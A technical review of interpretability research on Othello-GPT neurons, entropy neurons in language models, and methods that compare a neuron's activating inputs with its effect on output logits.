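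Maar saw many neurons with weights like these and tested whether they could explain flipping in general. Each rule consisted of a square that is already theirs, one of the eight directions, and the number of discs to flip before reaching that square. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For a given move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied, set the others to their average activations, and checked whether the model still marked the same discs as flipped.

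The test failed. Keeping the selected neurons was no better than averaging out all of them, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that most of the layer stayed active. Maar takes this as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Maar also says there may be a bug, because only the L1N1411 example, where the method worked, was thoroughly checked.

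The selection may have been too crude for the result to count strongly against rules. GELU's minimum is about -0.17, so Maar intended the cut-off of 0.17 to pick neurons that switch from off to on. But a neuron that averages 1.0 when the rule applies and 0.8 when it doesn't would also pass. L1N421 also does not fit the format well, because it ignores how many discs the move captured and fires even when the column did not flip.

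The failure is also compatible with the success of Singh and colleagues' decision trees. Their replacement test left neurons intact if they had no good tree, whereas Maar averaged out every neuron that did not match an applicable rule. Both results would follow if neurons like L1N1411 do part of the updating and neurons without a short description do the rest.

### A gradual boundary

The early layers contribute to move prediction as well as tracking the board. Lin and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. Legal moves already had somewhat higher logits than illegal ones in very early layers, and the gap widened gradually. The model's record of the board was mostly final around layer 5, and the last two layers settled which moves were legal.

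Illegal squares next to a disc also tended to have higher logits than other illegal squares. Lin and colleagues suspect that the model uses being next to a disc as a rough rule for legality, since every legal move must be next to one. After a move to A4, the squares around it have a new neighbour on every board, so an early neuron such as L0N260 could contribute directly by raising all their logits by a fixed amount. If it does, a faint pattern around A4 in its logit plot would be part of its function rather than a by-product of overlap.

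Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right and the first at which the model's top choices were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the top choices were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the board was right, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board record in late positions still changed the predicted moves, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the model still uses the record at that stage.

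A neuron's layer is therefore only a rough guide to which plot to use. A better guide would be the share of its output weights' squared length that lies in the span of the probe directions, and the share in the span of the unembedding columns. By chance, the first share would be about 24%, as for L5N1393, and the second about 12%, since there are only 60 squares to play on. For L1N421, the first share should be well above chance. If the second is too, the logit plot is worth examining more closely.

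## Layer-4 neurons that seemed to mark empty squares

Overlapping directions, which may explain the odd D1 value for L5N1393, also led to a larger misreading. While writing *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda drew a figure in which several layer-4 neurons each seemed to mark a single square as empty. At first he thought it would illustrate the post well. A comparison with the unembedding then suggested that these neurons raise the logits of moves to those squares, and he kept the figure as an example of how confusing probes can be.

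### The first reading

In Nanda's board summaries, many of the layer-4 neurons he looked at seemed to fire when one square was empty and some of its neighbours were filled. He also compared the probe's "empty" directions with the output weights of the layer-4 neurons whose activations varied most, and each neuron seemed to match the direction for one square. Nanda doesn't say how much the two groups of neurons overlap.

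When a neuron activates on boards where D1 is empty and its neighbours are filled, the pattern fits "D1 is legal" at least as well as "D1 is empty", because every legal move is to an empty square next to a disc. A neuron that works out whether D1 is empty and records this for later layers should also fire when D1 has no filled neighbours, as is the case for most empty squares early in a game.

This is only weak evidence, because the board summary of a neuron that fires late in the game will show filled neighbours anyway. A spectrum plot with four groups of positions would be more informative: D1 filled, D1 empty with no filled neighbours, D1 empty with filled neighbours but illegal, and D1 legal. A neuron that marks D1 as empty should fire about equally in the last three groups, while one that marks D1 as a legal move should fire only in the last.

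### Why emptiness should not need layer 4

Nanda doubted that the neurons marked empty squares because emptiness is easy to compute. Discs never leave the board, so apart from the four centre squares, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The model's input is the list of moves, so to tell whether D1 is empty, an attention head only has to look back for a move there. One attention layer can probably do this for the whole board, and the evidence from layer 0 suggests that it does. Working out which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent is harder.

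*How High Is 0.6?* roughly measures how unequal the two tasks are by comparing a linear probe that gets only a record of which player placed a disc on each square, ignoring flips, with one that also gets the residual stream. The two probes are equally accurate at labelling squares black, white or empty, but adding the residual stream raises accuracy by 18 percentage points when the labels are mine, theirs and empty.

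Still, a model may recompute something in a later layer. In *othello gpt 1* (2025), the follow-up to his first post, Wong describes an attention head in layer 2 of the 6 × 6 model that recomputes whether D4 is empty, even though layer 0 already computes which squares are empty. The head checks for an earlier move to D4 and outputs "D4 is not empty" if there is one and "D4 is empty" otherwise. The direction that encodes whether D4 is empty accounts for more than half of the variance in the head's output. Wong could not explain why the head exists.

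Othello-GPT also seems to finish working out filled squares later than empty ones. Mandal (2024), in *Ponderings on OthelloGPT*, measured a probe's errors layer by layer. The probe recognized empty squares about as well after layer 1 as it did later, but for filled squares, the error on the worst square did not come close to the average until layer 4. If Mandal used the same probe throughout, some of those errors may come from applying it to layers it was not trained on. Nanda's argument makes it unlikely that layer-4 neurons compute emptiness, but does not rule it out.

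### A closer match with the unembedding

Nanda then compared the neurons' output weights with the unembedding, as a logit plot does. The match was closer than with the probe: the cosine similarity was about 0.8 to 0.9. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. According to Cao and colleagues, two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 in absolute value. Nanda called values of 0.3 striking in a similar plot of layer-3 neurons and the mine/theirs directions.

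The output vectors of these neurons have a cosine of 0.8 to 0.9 with the logit direction of a single move, so 64% to 81% of their squared length (the cosine squared) lies along that direction. The simplest explanation is that these neurons promote moves, as L5N1393 does.

The match with the "empty" probe could then be a side effect of how Nanda trained the probe. Training uses any direction that helps predict whether a square is empty. The probe used the residual stream after layer 6, when the model has already raised the logits of most legal moves. A square with a high logit is almost certainly empty, so including the logit direction can improve the probe's predictions.

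An average square is empty in about half of all positions and legal in about an eighth, so a high logit would identify roughly a quarter of the empty cases. The other empty squares have low logits, as filled squares do, so the probe still needs the real emptiness signal, and its direction would be a mixture of the emptiness and logit directions. Nanda suspects that other information in the late residual stream partly obscures the emptiness signal, which would make the logit shortcut more useful.

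Wong interprets some attention heads in the 6 × 6 model's last layer in the same way. Their output has a sizeable component along the "empty" directions, and Wong attributes this to spillover from writing logits, though he did not test this. The explanation might also apply to L1N360, a layer-1 neuron in Othello-GPT. Its output weights matched the probe, so Mandal took it to compute that D2 is empty, but Mandal did not compare the weights with the unembedding.

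### The overlap in two dimensions

A small example shows how large the side effect can be. Let u be the direction of D1's unembedding column and e the probe's direction for "D1 is empty", both of length 1:

u = (1, 0)

e = (0.6, 0.8)

Their cosine is 0.6. To find out whether a neuron writes anything along e beyond what it shares with u, we can subtract the shared part:

e − (e · u) u = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

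Scaled to length 1, this is r = (0, 1). The table compares three possible neurons.

| What the neuron writes | Output weights | Cosine with u | Cosine with e | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the logit direction | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only the probe's direction | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Equal amounts of both | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The first neuron writes only along the unembedding, yet it scores 0.6 on the probe. A probe plot would highlight D1, and the neuron would seem to mark that square as empty. Its cosine with r is 0, so the whole match comes from the overlap between the probe and the unembedding.

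The same relation holds in 512 dimensions. If c is the cosine between u and e, then for any output weights w:

cos(w, e) = c · cos(w, u) + √(1 − c²) · cos(w, r)

Suppose a real neuron has a cosine of 0.85 with the unembedding column, and c is 0.6. The overlap alone predicts a cosine of 0.51 with the probe, so a measured value of 0.51 needs no further explanation. If the measured value is 0.65, the cosine with r is 0.175, about five times the value expected by chance, so the neuron probably also writes to the part of the probe's direction that the unembedding column lacks.

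Nanda reports neither c nor the neurons' cosines with the probe, so this test can't be done from the published figures. Those figures also don't rule out a second component. A neuron whose cosine with u is 0.9 can have a cosine of up to 0.44 with r, and if its cosine with u is 0.8, the limit rises to 0.6. But the model is public, and the test needs only three dot products per neuron.

### Limits of the subtraction

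A cosine of 0 with r would show that the neuron adds nothing along r, but it would not rule out that the neuron changes the model's record of emptiness, because the same u and e could come from two different models.

Every number in the table is the same in two different cases. In the first, the model stores emptiness along (0, 1), and the probe has learned (0.6, 0.8) because it mixed in the logit direction. Subtracting the overlap then recovers the true emptiness direction, and a neuron that writes only along u has no effect on emptiness. In the second, the model stores emptiness along (0.6, 0.8), and later layers read it there. The subtraction then removes part of the real signal, and a neuron that writes only along u changes what later layers read about D1 by 0.6 for every unit it writes.

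Training a probe on the residual stream just after layer 0's attention heads would help to show whether the overlap between "empty" directions and the unembedding in later layers is an artefact of the probe. The model has hardly begun to work out legal moves at that point, so the probe would gain little from using move logits to predict which squares are empty. If its "empty" directions do not overlap with the unembedding, the later overlap is probably an artefact.

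Two results from Nanda and colleagues suggest the artefact may be only part of the explanation. They found that probes trained at different layers point in similar directions, although they averaged the similarity over "mine", "theirs" and "empty". They also calculated the vector that layer-0 heads write when someone has played on a square. Its average cosine similarity with the probe's "empty" direction was −0.862, so that direction is close to a plain "not played" signal.

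This limits how much of the probe can be a shortcut. A vector with a cosine of 0.862 with one direction can have a cosine of at most 0.51 with any perpendicular direction. If the 0.862 figure also holds for the probe in the neuron plot, and that probe has a cosine above 0.51 with the unembedding column, then the "not played" signal from layer 0 must itself overlap with the unembedding.

### Overlap that helps the model

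Nanda's second interpretation is that the model may have learned to align the direction for "A4 is empty" with A4's unembedding column because a filled square is never a legal move. If the model writes emptiness partly along the logit direction, it raises the logit of every empty square and lowers the logit of every filled one, with no further computation.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that networks can benefit from overlap of this sort. They studied how a network stores which words occur in a piece of internet text when it has more words to represent than dimensions. The network arranged features that tended to occur together so that they reinforced each other, whereas researchers usually treat overlap between features as noise that the network has to filter out.

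The overlaps that Wong found in the 6 × 6 model fit this pattern. When a neuron correctly promotes F1, the signal it adds that F1 is empty is always true, but the signal it adds about a neighbouring disc may be false, because F1 could be legal along a different line. In *othello gpt 0*, the probe for emptiness indeed stays nearly perfect through most of the model, unlike the mine/theirs probe.

On this interpretation, "marks D1 as empty" and "raises D1's logit" describe the same output. But the neuron may not be the model's source for the fact that D1 is empty. If it fires only when the discs around D1 make a move there likely, it is inactive in many positions where D1 is empty, and the model must get that information elsewhere.

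Later work on probes does not settle which interpretation is right. In Lee and colleagues' structured probe, the three states of a square differ mainly in whether the square is empty or filled. But the probe's directions nearly match those of ordinary linear probes, so both would share any logit shortcut. Cao and colleagues trained a probe after layer 5 to sort moves into four classes: legal, onto a filled square, without a flanking line, and out of turn. It classified 78% of moves correctly, which suggests that the model partly distinguishes the reasons a move can be illegal. However, the probe classifies the move just played, whereas the layer-4 neurons concern possible next moves.

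Decision trees like those of Singh and colleagues could show whether each of these layer-4 neurons depends only on D1 or also on the discs around that square. Singh and colleagues group layer 4 with the layers that build the board, and layers 5 and 6 with those that select legal moves.

### Pushing a filled square towards "empty"

Removing the neurons would probably not settle the question. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used ablation to separate parts of a language model that support a concept from parts that support the next word. When they removed dictionary features that contributed only to a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, the average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's top next word never changed. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and barely affected the probe score.

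The layer-4 neurons match both the probe and the unembedding, so they resemble the features that Palit and colleagues found in both groups. Removing those features lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. A similar result in Othello-GPT would only confirm the overlap.

A better experiment would use the fact that an empty square affects other moves. In some positions, C0 is legal only because D1 is theirs and E2 is mine on the same diagonal, so C0 would be illegal if D1 were empty. In such a position, the experiment would add the typical output of a layer-4 neuron for D1 to the residual stream after layer 4. D1's logit should rise under either interpretation, but C0's should fall only if later layers use this output as a sign that D1 is empty.

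Splitting the neuron's output into the part along D1's unembedding column and the part perpendicular to it, and adding each separately, would give three main outcomes:

| C0's logit with the part along the column | C0's logit with the perpendicular part | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The neuron only promotes D1 |
| Falls | Unchanged | Later layers read emptiness from the logit direction, so both descriptions are right |
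| Unchanged | Falls | The neuron promotes D1 and separately marks it as empty |

The same push should affect C0 much less in control positions, where a second line that avoids D1 also makes C0 legal. Singh and colleagues' control lines are based on the same idea.

Nanda and colleagues edited the board record by flipping some discs and "erasing" others, which they did by pushing along the full "empty" direction. The model's predicted moves then largely matched the edited board. The edit worked about as well as the older gradient-based method, which left 0.11 errors per position, compared with 2.73 without an edit. Later layers therefore respond to the probe's direction, but the push included the part of that direction shared with the unembedding, so it is unclear which part they respond to. The predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers. So if C0 did not respond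 to a push after layer 4 alone, the next step would be to repeat the push after layers 5 and 6 before concluding that the neuron only promotes D1.

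## Neurons that affect all outputs at once

The layer-4 neurons each match one square in both the probe plot and the logit plot, but other neurons don't correspond to any one square. Some depend more on the stage of the game than on any pattern of discs, and some change every probability together. For these neurons, either plot can look blank or diffuse even if the neuron is important.

### Clock neurons in Othello-GPT

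Lin and colleagues noticed in 2024 that some of Othello-GPT's neurons, which they call clock neurons, depend more on the move number than on which moves the players made. Their example, L0N18, fires only in some phases of the game. These neurons seem to get the move number from the positional encoding, a vector that the model adds before layer 0 and that depends only on a move's place in the sequence.

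The board summary of a clock neuron shows a typical board for its phase of the game. For an early neuron, the centre is full, the squares around it are partly full, and the edges and corners are empty. For a late neuron, nearly everything is full. In both cases, a disc is slightly more likely to be theirs than mine, because the opponent has just captured something. A reader could easily mistake the early neuron for one that detects empty corners.

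Subtracting base rates from the same stage of the game removes the whole pattern, which is a good clue that the neuron tracks how far the game has progressed. The pattern's symmetry is another clue. The starting position looks the same after reflection in either diagonal, so the average board at move 10 over many random games does too. A neuron that responds to one particular line would usually have an average board without this symmetry.

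Plotting the activation against the move number is a more direct check, but it can't separate the move number from the number of discs, since every move adds exactly one. The activation of a dictionary feature that Zhang found in layer 1 of the 6 × 6 model climbs from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32, as it might if the feature tracked the move number. But the decision tree that describes the feature tests for at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves, and the number of legal moves depends on the board. One could test L0N18 by replacing the positional vector with that of another move, keeping the moves the same, and seeing whether the activation changes to match. The trees that Singh and colleagues fitted would not help much, because the move number was not among their inputs.

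Lin and colleagues suggest that clock neurons adjust the logits of edge and corner moves over the game. These moves are impossible at first, then rare, and become more likely to be legal later, except perhaps in the last few moves, when hardly any squares are left. A late clock neuron could raise their logits a little, and an early one could lower them.

This is a hypothesis, and Lin and colleagues say it is still unclear how the model uses these neurons. If the effect is direct, the logit plot should show a bright or dark border instead of a single square. But L0N18 can also act through seven later layers, so a blank plot would not count against the hypothesis. A better test would be to fix the clock neurons at their average activations. If the hypothesis is right, edge and corner logits should then rise early in the game and fall late.

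Some neurons in language models have a measured effect on all outputs at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. One of them, L23N417 in Pythia 410M, moves the output towards the distribution of token frequencies in text, which is a sensible fallback when the model is uncertain.

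L23N417's output weights lower the logits of common tokens and raise those of rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues' explanation is that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so moving towards the true frequencies means lowering them. Someone who saw only the top of this neuron's logit list would probably conclude that it is related to rare words.

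### Directions that the unembedding ignores

The main subject of the same study is entropy neurons, whose logit plots are nearly blank. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, from zero when one outcome has all the probability to its highest value when all outcomes are equally likely. Gurnee and colleagues had named these neurons after finding that increasing their activation changed the output's entropy more than increasing the activation of other neurons did.

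Stolfo and colleagues looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights and little effect on the relative sizes of the logits. To measure this effect, they computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and each token's column of the unembedding, then took the variance across tokens. A low variance means that the neuron either barely changes any logit or changes them all by about the same amount, which cancels in the softmax.

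Six neurons that affect all outputs at once were selected. They are puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so the weights of a neuron that did nothing should have shrunk. They also can't be passing information to later neurons, because they are in the last layer.

All six neurons write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Stolfo and colleagues found these by ranking GPT-2 Small's directions by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them; the strength dropped to nearly zero for the last dozen or so. There is no obvious reason for any direction to go unused, since the model has only 768 numbers to turn into 50,257 logits.

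Dropout may encourage this. Stolfo and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. With dropout, the unembedding amplified most directions less, and the reduction was largest for the ten or so directions it amplified least.

### How the scale changes every probability

A vector in an ignored direction still makes the final residual stream longer, and LayerNorm divides the stream by a scale σ that is proportional to its length (after subtracting the mean). With x as the final stream and u_t as the column for token t,

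logit of t = (x · u_t) / σ

If a neuron adds a vector perpendicular to every u_t, the numerator, x · u_t, stays the same and σ changes. Suppose x · u_t is 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens, σ is 1, and the neuron adds a vector that is also perpendicular to x and √3 times as long as x. By Pythagoras, the sum is √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long as x, so σ becomes 2 and the three fractions become 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | x · u_t | Logit at σ = 1 | Probability | Logit at σ = 2 | Probability |
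|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The ranking is the same, but the model is much less confident. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 (the maximum for three tokens is 1.10). Yet w_out · u_t is zero for every token, so the neuron's logit plot is blank. A real neuron would add a far shorter vector and have a smaller effect. It can also make the model more confident, either by firing less than usual or by cancelling part of what is already in the ignored directions. Both make σ smaller, which spreads the logits out.

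The formula for the direct effect leaves out all of this because it holds σ fixed at its value in that run. This is a reasonable simplification for most last-layer neurons.

### Ablation with the scale fixed and free

To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, replacing its activation with its average both times. In one version they let LayerNorm recompute σ, which gives the total effect on the model's loss. In the other they held σ at its original value, which leaves only the effect through the logit directions. The share that goes through LayerNorm is then

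1 − (effect with σ fixed) / (effect with σ free)

In GPT-2 Small, they ran this on 25,600 tokens of web text for the six entropy neurons and 100 random ones. Fixing σ made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it.

The LayerNorm share reached about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain this gap, but they did not investigate them in detail. The mechanism therefore occurs in several model families, though in some of them even the strongest entropy neurons work mostly in other ways.

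The neurons' activations suggest that they reduce the model's confidence when it would otherwise be very high. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict very confidently by copying. L11N2378 fired more during the repeat. When they capped its activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. In natural text with short repeated phrases, the drop was at most 20%.

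L11N2378 therefore works as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Disabling three of the attention heads that do the copying brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repeat. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the context.

Only ablation shows that L11N2378 makes the model less confident in the copied token. The texts that activate the neuron would suggest that it responds to repetition, so a reader might guess that it helps the model copy. The logit plot would not rule out this guess, since it shows no preference for any token.

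### Later tests in language models

The most direct confirmation comes from models without LayerNorm's variable scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced σ with a fixed number throughout the GPT-2 models, one step at a time, and fine-tuned them to adapt. Fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the fixed-scale version.

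A control copy with the same amount of fine-tuning but normal LayerNorm also showed a weaker effect, so fine-tuning explains part of the drop but not why the effect disappeared completely. The model with the fixed scale was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think losing the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

They also measured the fixed-σ formula's error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effect. Heads can write larger vectors than single neurons, so this figure may not apply to neurons, but the error has the same source. When a component changes σ, it changes each token's logit in proportion to the logit that the rest of the model gives that token. This change varies from one input to the next, so no plot based on weights alone can include it.

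*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, so these neurons do not seem to explain why the models' confidence differs after that training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined dictionary features that line up with the ignored directions. Some changed the output's entropy much more than random features did, and the change shrank when the researchers intervened on the normalization step. Others had a negligible effect on entropy. A neuron with a blank logit plot may therefore still affect the output, but the blank plot alone is not enough to identify it as an entropy neuron.

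### Searching for entropy neurons in Othello-GPT

Nobody seems to have published a search for entropy neurons in Othello-GPT, although the model could use them to bring the probabilities of legal moves closer together. Suppose that in the earlier example, where three legal moves have logits of 9, 11 and 12, the other 57 squares have logits of 0.

| | C0 | D5 | F3 | All illegal squares | Average loss |
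|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ unchanged | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% | 0.02% | 1.68 |
| σ doubled | 11.3% | 30.8% | 50.7% | 7.2% | 1.35 |

Doubling σ lowers the loss but gives 7.2% of the probability to illegal moves. Lowering only the highest logits, as the layer-7 suppressors may do, avoids this problem and could bring the loss down to 1.10.

Entropy neurons might be more useful when the model misclassifies which moves are legal, because a smaller gap between the logits raises the probability of a wrongly rejected move. A neuron that reduces the effect of such mistakes might fire mostly at the stages of the game where the model makes more of them. Someone looking only at its activations could then mistake it for a clock neuron.

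The search would need a different criterion from the one for GPT-2 Small. In that model, a random vector has only about 1.6% of its squared length in the dozen ignored directions, so a neuron that writes almost entirely to them stands out. Othello-GPT has only 61 outputs and a 512-dimensional residual stream, so at least 451 directions have no direct effect on any logit, and a random vector has about 88% of its squared length in them. In layers 0 to 6, a neuron may also write to those directions to pass information about the board to later layers.

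Anything layer-7 neurons write to those directions can affect the output only through σ. A search for entropy neurons could start by ablating each layer-7 neuron that has large output weights and a faint logit plot, once with σ fixed and once with σ free. A neuron is an entropy neuron if ablating it changes the loss mainly when σ is free, and changes the model's confidence but rarely the order of its predicted moves.

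## The same comparison measured in language models

Most of the Othello evidence comes from single neurons that someone had a reason to examine, so it can't show how often a neuron's activating boards and its logit plot agree. For language models, Nanda listed as an open problem how closely a neuron's effect on the logits matches the pattern in the texts that activate it most, and what explains the cases where the two seem unrelated. Researchers have since tested thousands of neurons and dictionary features. The activating texts are usually a better guide than the output weights to what makes a neuron or feature fire, but the reverse is usually true for its effect on the model's text. For ordinary neurons, even the output weights predict that effect only modestly better than chance.

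### Three automatic descriptions

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of collecting evidence about a neuron or feature. In each case, the language model GPT-4o mini turns the evidence into a short description.

MaxAct is the counterpart of a board summary. Its evidence is the five texts with the highest activations.

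VocabProj is the counterpart of a logit plot. It applies the final LayerNorm and the unembedding W_U to the output direction v, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U LayerNorm(v)

The evidence is the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

TokenChange measures the effect by fixing the activation at a chosen value while the model processes 32 random passages. It then averages the change in each token's logit and keeps the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking. Like ablation, it includes effects through later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

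MaxAct needs by far the most computation, because the model has to process a large body of text first. For all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that VocabProj needs about 140 times less computation and TokenChange about 390 times less. This matters less for Othello-GPT, where 50 games are often enough.

Much of the evidence concerns features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common form of the dictionary learning that He and colleagues applied to Othello. At any point in a text, nearly all of an SAE's features have zero activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and 2,560 ordinary neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

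### Testing a description from both sides

In the input-based test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers take the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the average of these is higher for the first five.

The output-based test checks whether a feature's description fits the feature's effect on the text the model generates. The researchers set the feature's activation to specific values while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same for two other random features. Each feature gets a set of 12 texts, from three openings and four activation values. The researchers choose values that change the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, because otherwise features with large effects would be easier to identify. A language model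 then picks which of the three sets fits the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

Two of the four values are positive and two are negative, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses. A description with the right topic but the wrong sign can therefore pass. In an Othello version of this test, "affects C0" would count as a good description of both a layer-5 neuron that raises C0's logit and a layer-7 neuron that lowers it. But the logit plot mainly adds the sign for those layer-7 neurons, so the scores below are weak evidence about that benefit.

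### Scores by model and type of unit

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input-based test, then the percentage that passed the output-based test. The margins of error are one to three points.

| Evidence | Gemma-2 2B, residual-stream features | Gemma-2 2B, MLP features | Llama-3.1 8B, residual-stream features | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
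| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The last column is the most relevant to Othello-GPT because it covers neurons. MaxAct descriptions of neurons did well on the input-based test but scored 36.9% on the output-based test, barely better than guessing. Describing the inputs more accurately hardly improved the output-based score. A more elaborate version of MaxAct, which generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations, scored 89.8% on the input-based test and 39% on the output-based test.

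VocabProj scored higher on the output side, at 45.8%, but still failed more than half the time. The descriptions may not be the only cause. Output-based scores were also low for MLP features in Gemma-2, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these features are harder to steer because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually. If forcing a neuron's activation leaves the topic of the text unchanged, even a perfect description won't help anyone pick out the right set.

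VocabProj does not always beat MaxAct on the output side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that both output-side methods beat MaxAct on this test for all models and feature types. But for the residual-stream features of Llama-3.1 8B, VocabProj scored 7.6 points lower than MaxAct, and TokenChange about the same. For those features, the activating texts were a good guide to a feature's effect.

The input-based scores are hard to compare between neurons and SAE features. An SAE feature's activation is usually zero, so if none of the ten sentences activates it, the averages tie and the description fails. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so ties are unlikely and even a useless description should pass about half the time. This makes VocabProj's 71.2% for neurons less impressive than it looks.

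VocabProj's output-based scores gradually improved with depth. That fits the direct-effect formula, which omits effects through later layers, because early layers have more layers after them to act through. TokenChange includes these indirect effects, but for neurons its average score over all layers was no better than VocabProj's. This may be because effects through later layers vary from text to text, as they vary from board to board for Othello-GPT's early neurons, so averaging over random passages hides much of them.

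### Combining the evidence

Combining the methods helped most for Gemma-2's residual-stream features. When GPT-4o mini received all the evidence at once, its descriptions scored about ten points higher than those from the best single method on the input-based test and eight points higher on the output-based test.

For neurons, pooling the evidence improved the input-based score little and gave a lower output-based score than VocabProj alone. Joining the three finished descriptions worked better, keeping almost all of MaxAct's input-based score and coming within about a point of VocabProj's output-based score. For all three groups of SAE features, the joined descriptions had the highest output-based score in the table. A reader does something similar when using a board summary and a logit plot side by side without merging them into one label.

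The researchers also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, which comes closest to answering Nanda's question:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both describe genres of storytelling |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones; days, weeks and months |
| One more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching |
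| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places and organizations; self-reflection |

The 41% probably overstates the agreement, because the comparison included only descriptions that passed both tests. The comparison also covered SAE features, which tend to have more consistent meanings than neurons.

Descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs can be more informative when they complement each other than when they match. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Similarly, the boards that activate L5N1393 in Othello-GPT show which discs must be in place, and the logit plot shows which move those discs support.

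### Finding inputs for seemingly dead features

Some features never fire on any text that researchers have run through the model, so MaxAct cannot describe them. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of the features seemed dead in this sense. But a dead feature still has an output direction, which may help researchers guess which inputs would activate it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features and made about 1,600 prompts for each. Some prompts were sentences that a language model wrote from the output-side descriptions, and the rest were random combinations of the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features at least once, but only 9.1% of the MLP features. For 73% of the activated features, a single token at the start of a text was enough.

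With 1,600 attempts per feature, some successes might be luck. How much the output weights helped depends on how often the same number of random tokens would have worked. Still, the results show that a feature can seem dead simply because the sample of texts was too narrow.

The same approach could help with rare flanking lines in Othello. A neuron that responds only to a line with five or six captured discs might never fire in 50 games. If its logit plot has one bright square, a researcher could construct games in which long lines lead to that square and check whether the neuron fires.

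### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared activating tokens with projected tokens directly, without written descriptions. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens with the highest VocabProj scores. They also took at least 20 texts that activate the feature strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The input score is

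input score = activating tokens that are on the list / all activating tokens

The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to produce a token on the list. The researchers add a large amount to the feature's activation while the model processes the phrase "In my experience,". They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If p is its probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary,

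output score = (1 − r/V) p with the added activation − (1 − r/V) p without it

For any token near the top of the ranking, 1 − r/V is close to 1, so in practice a high output score means that the added activation gives a listed token a high probability.

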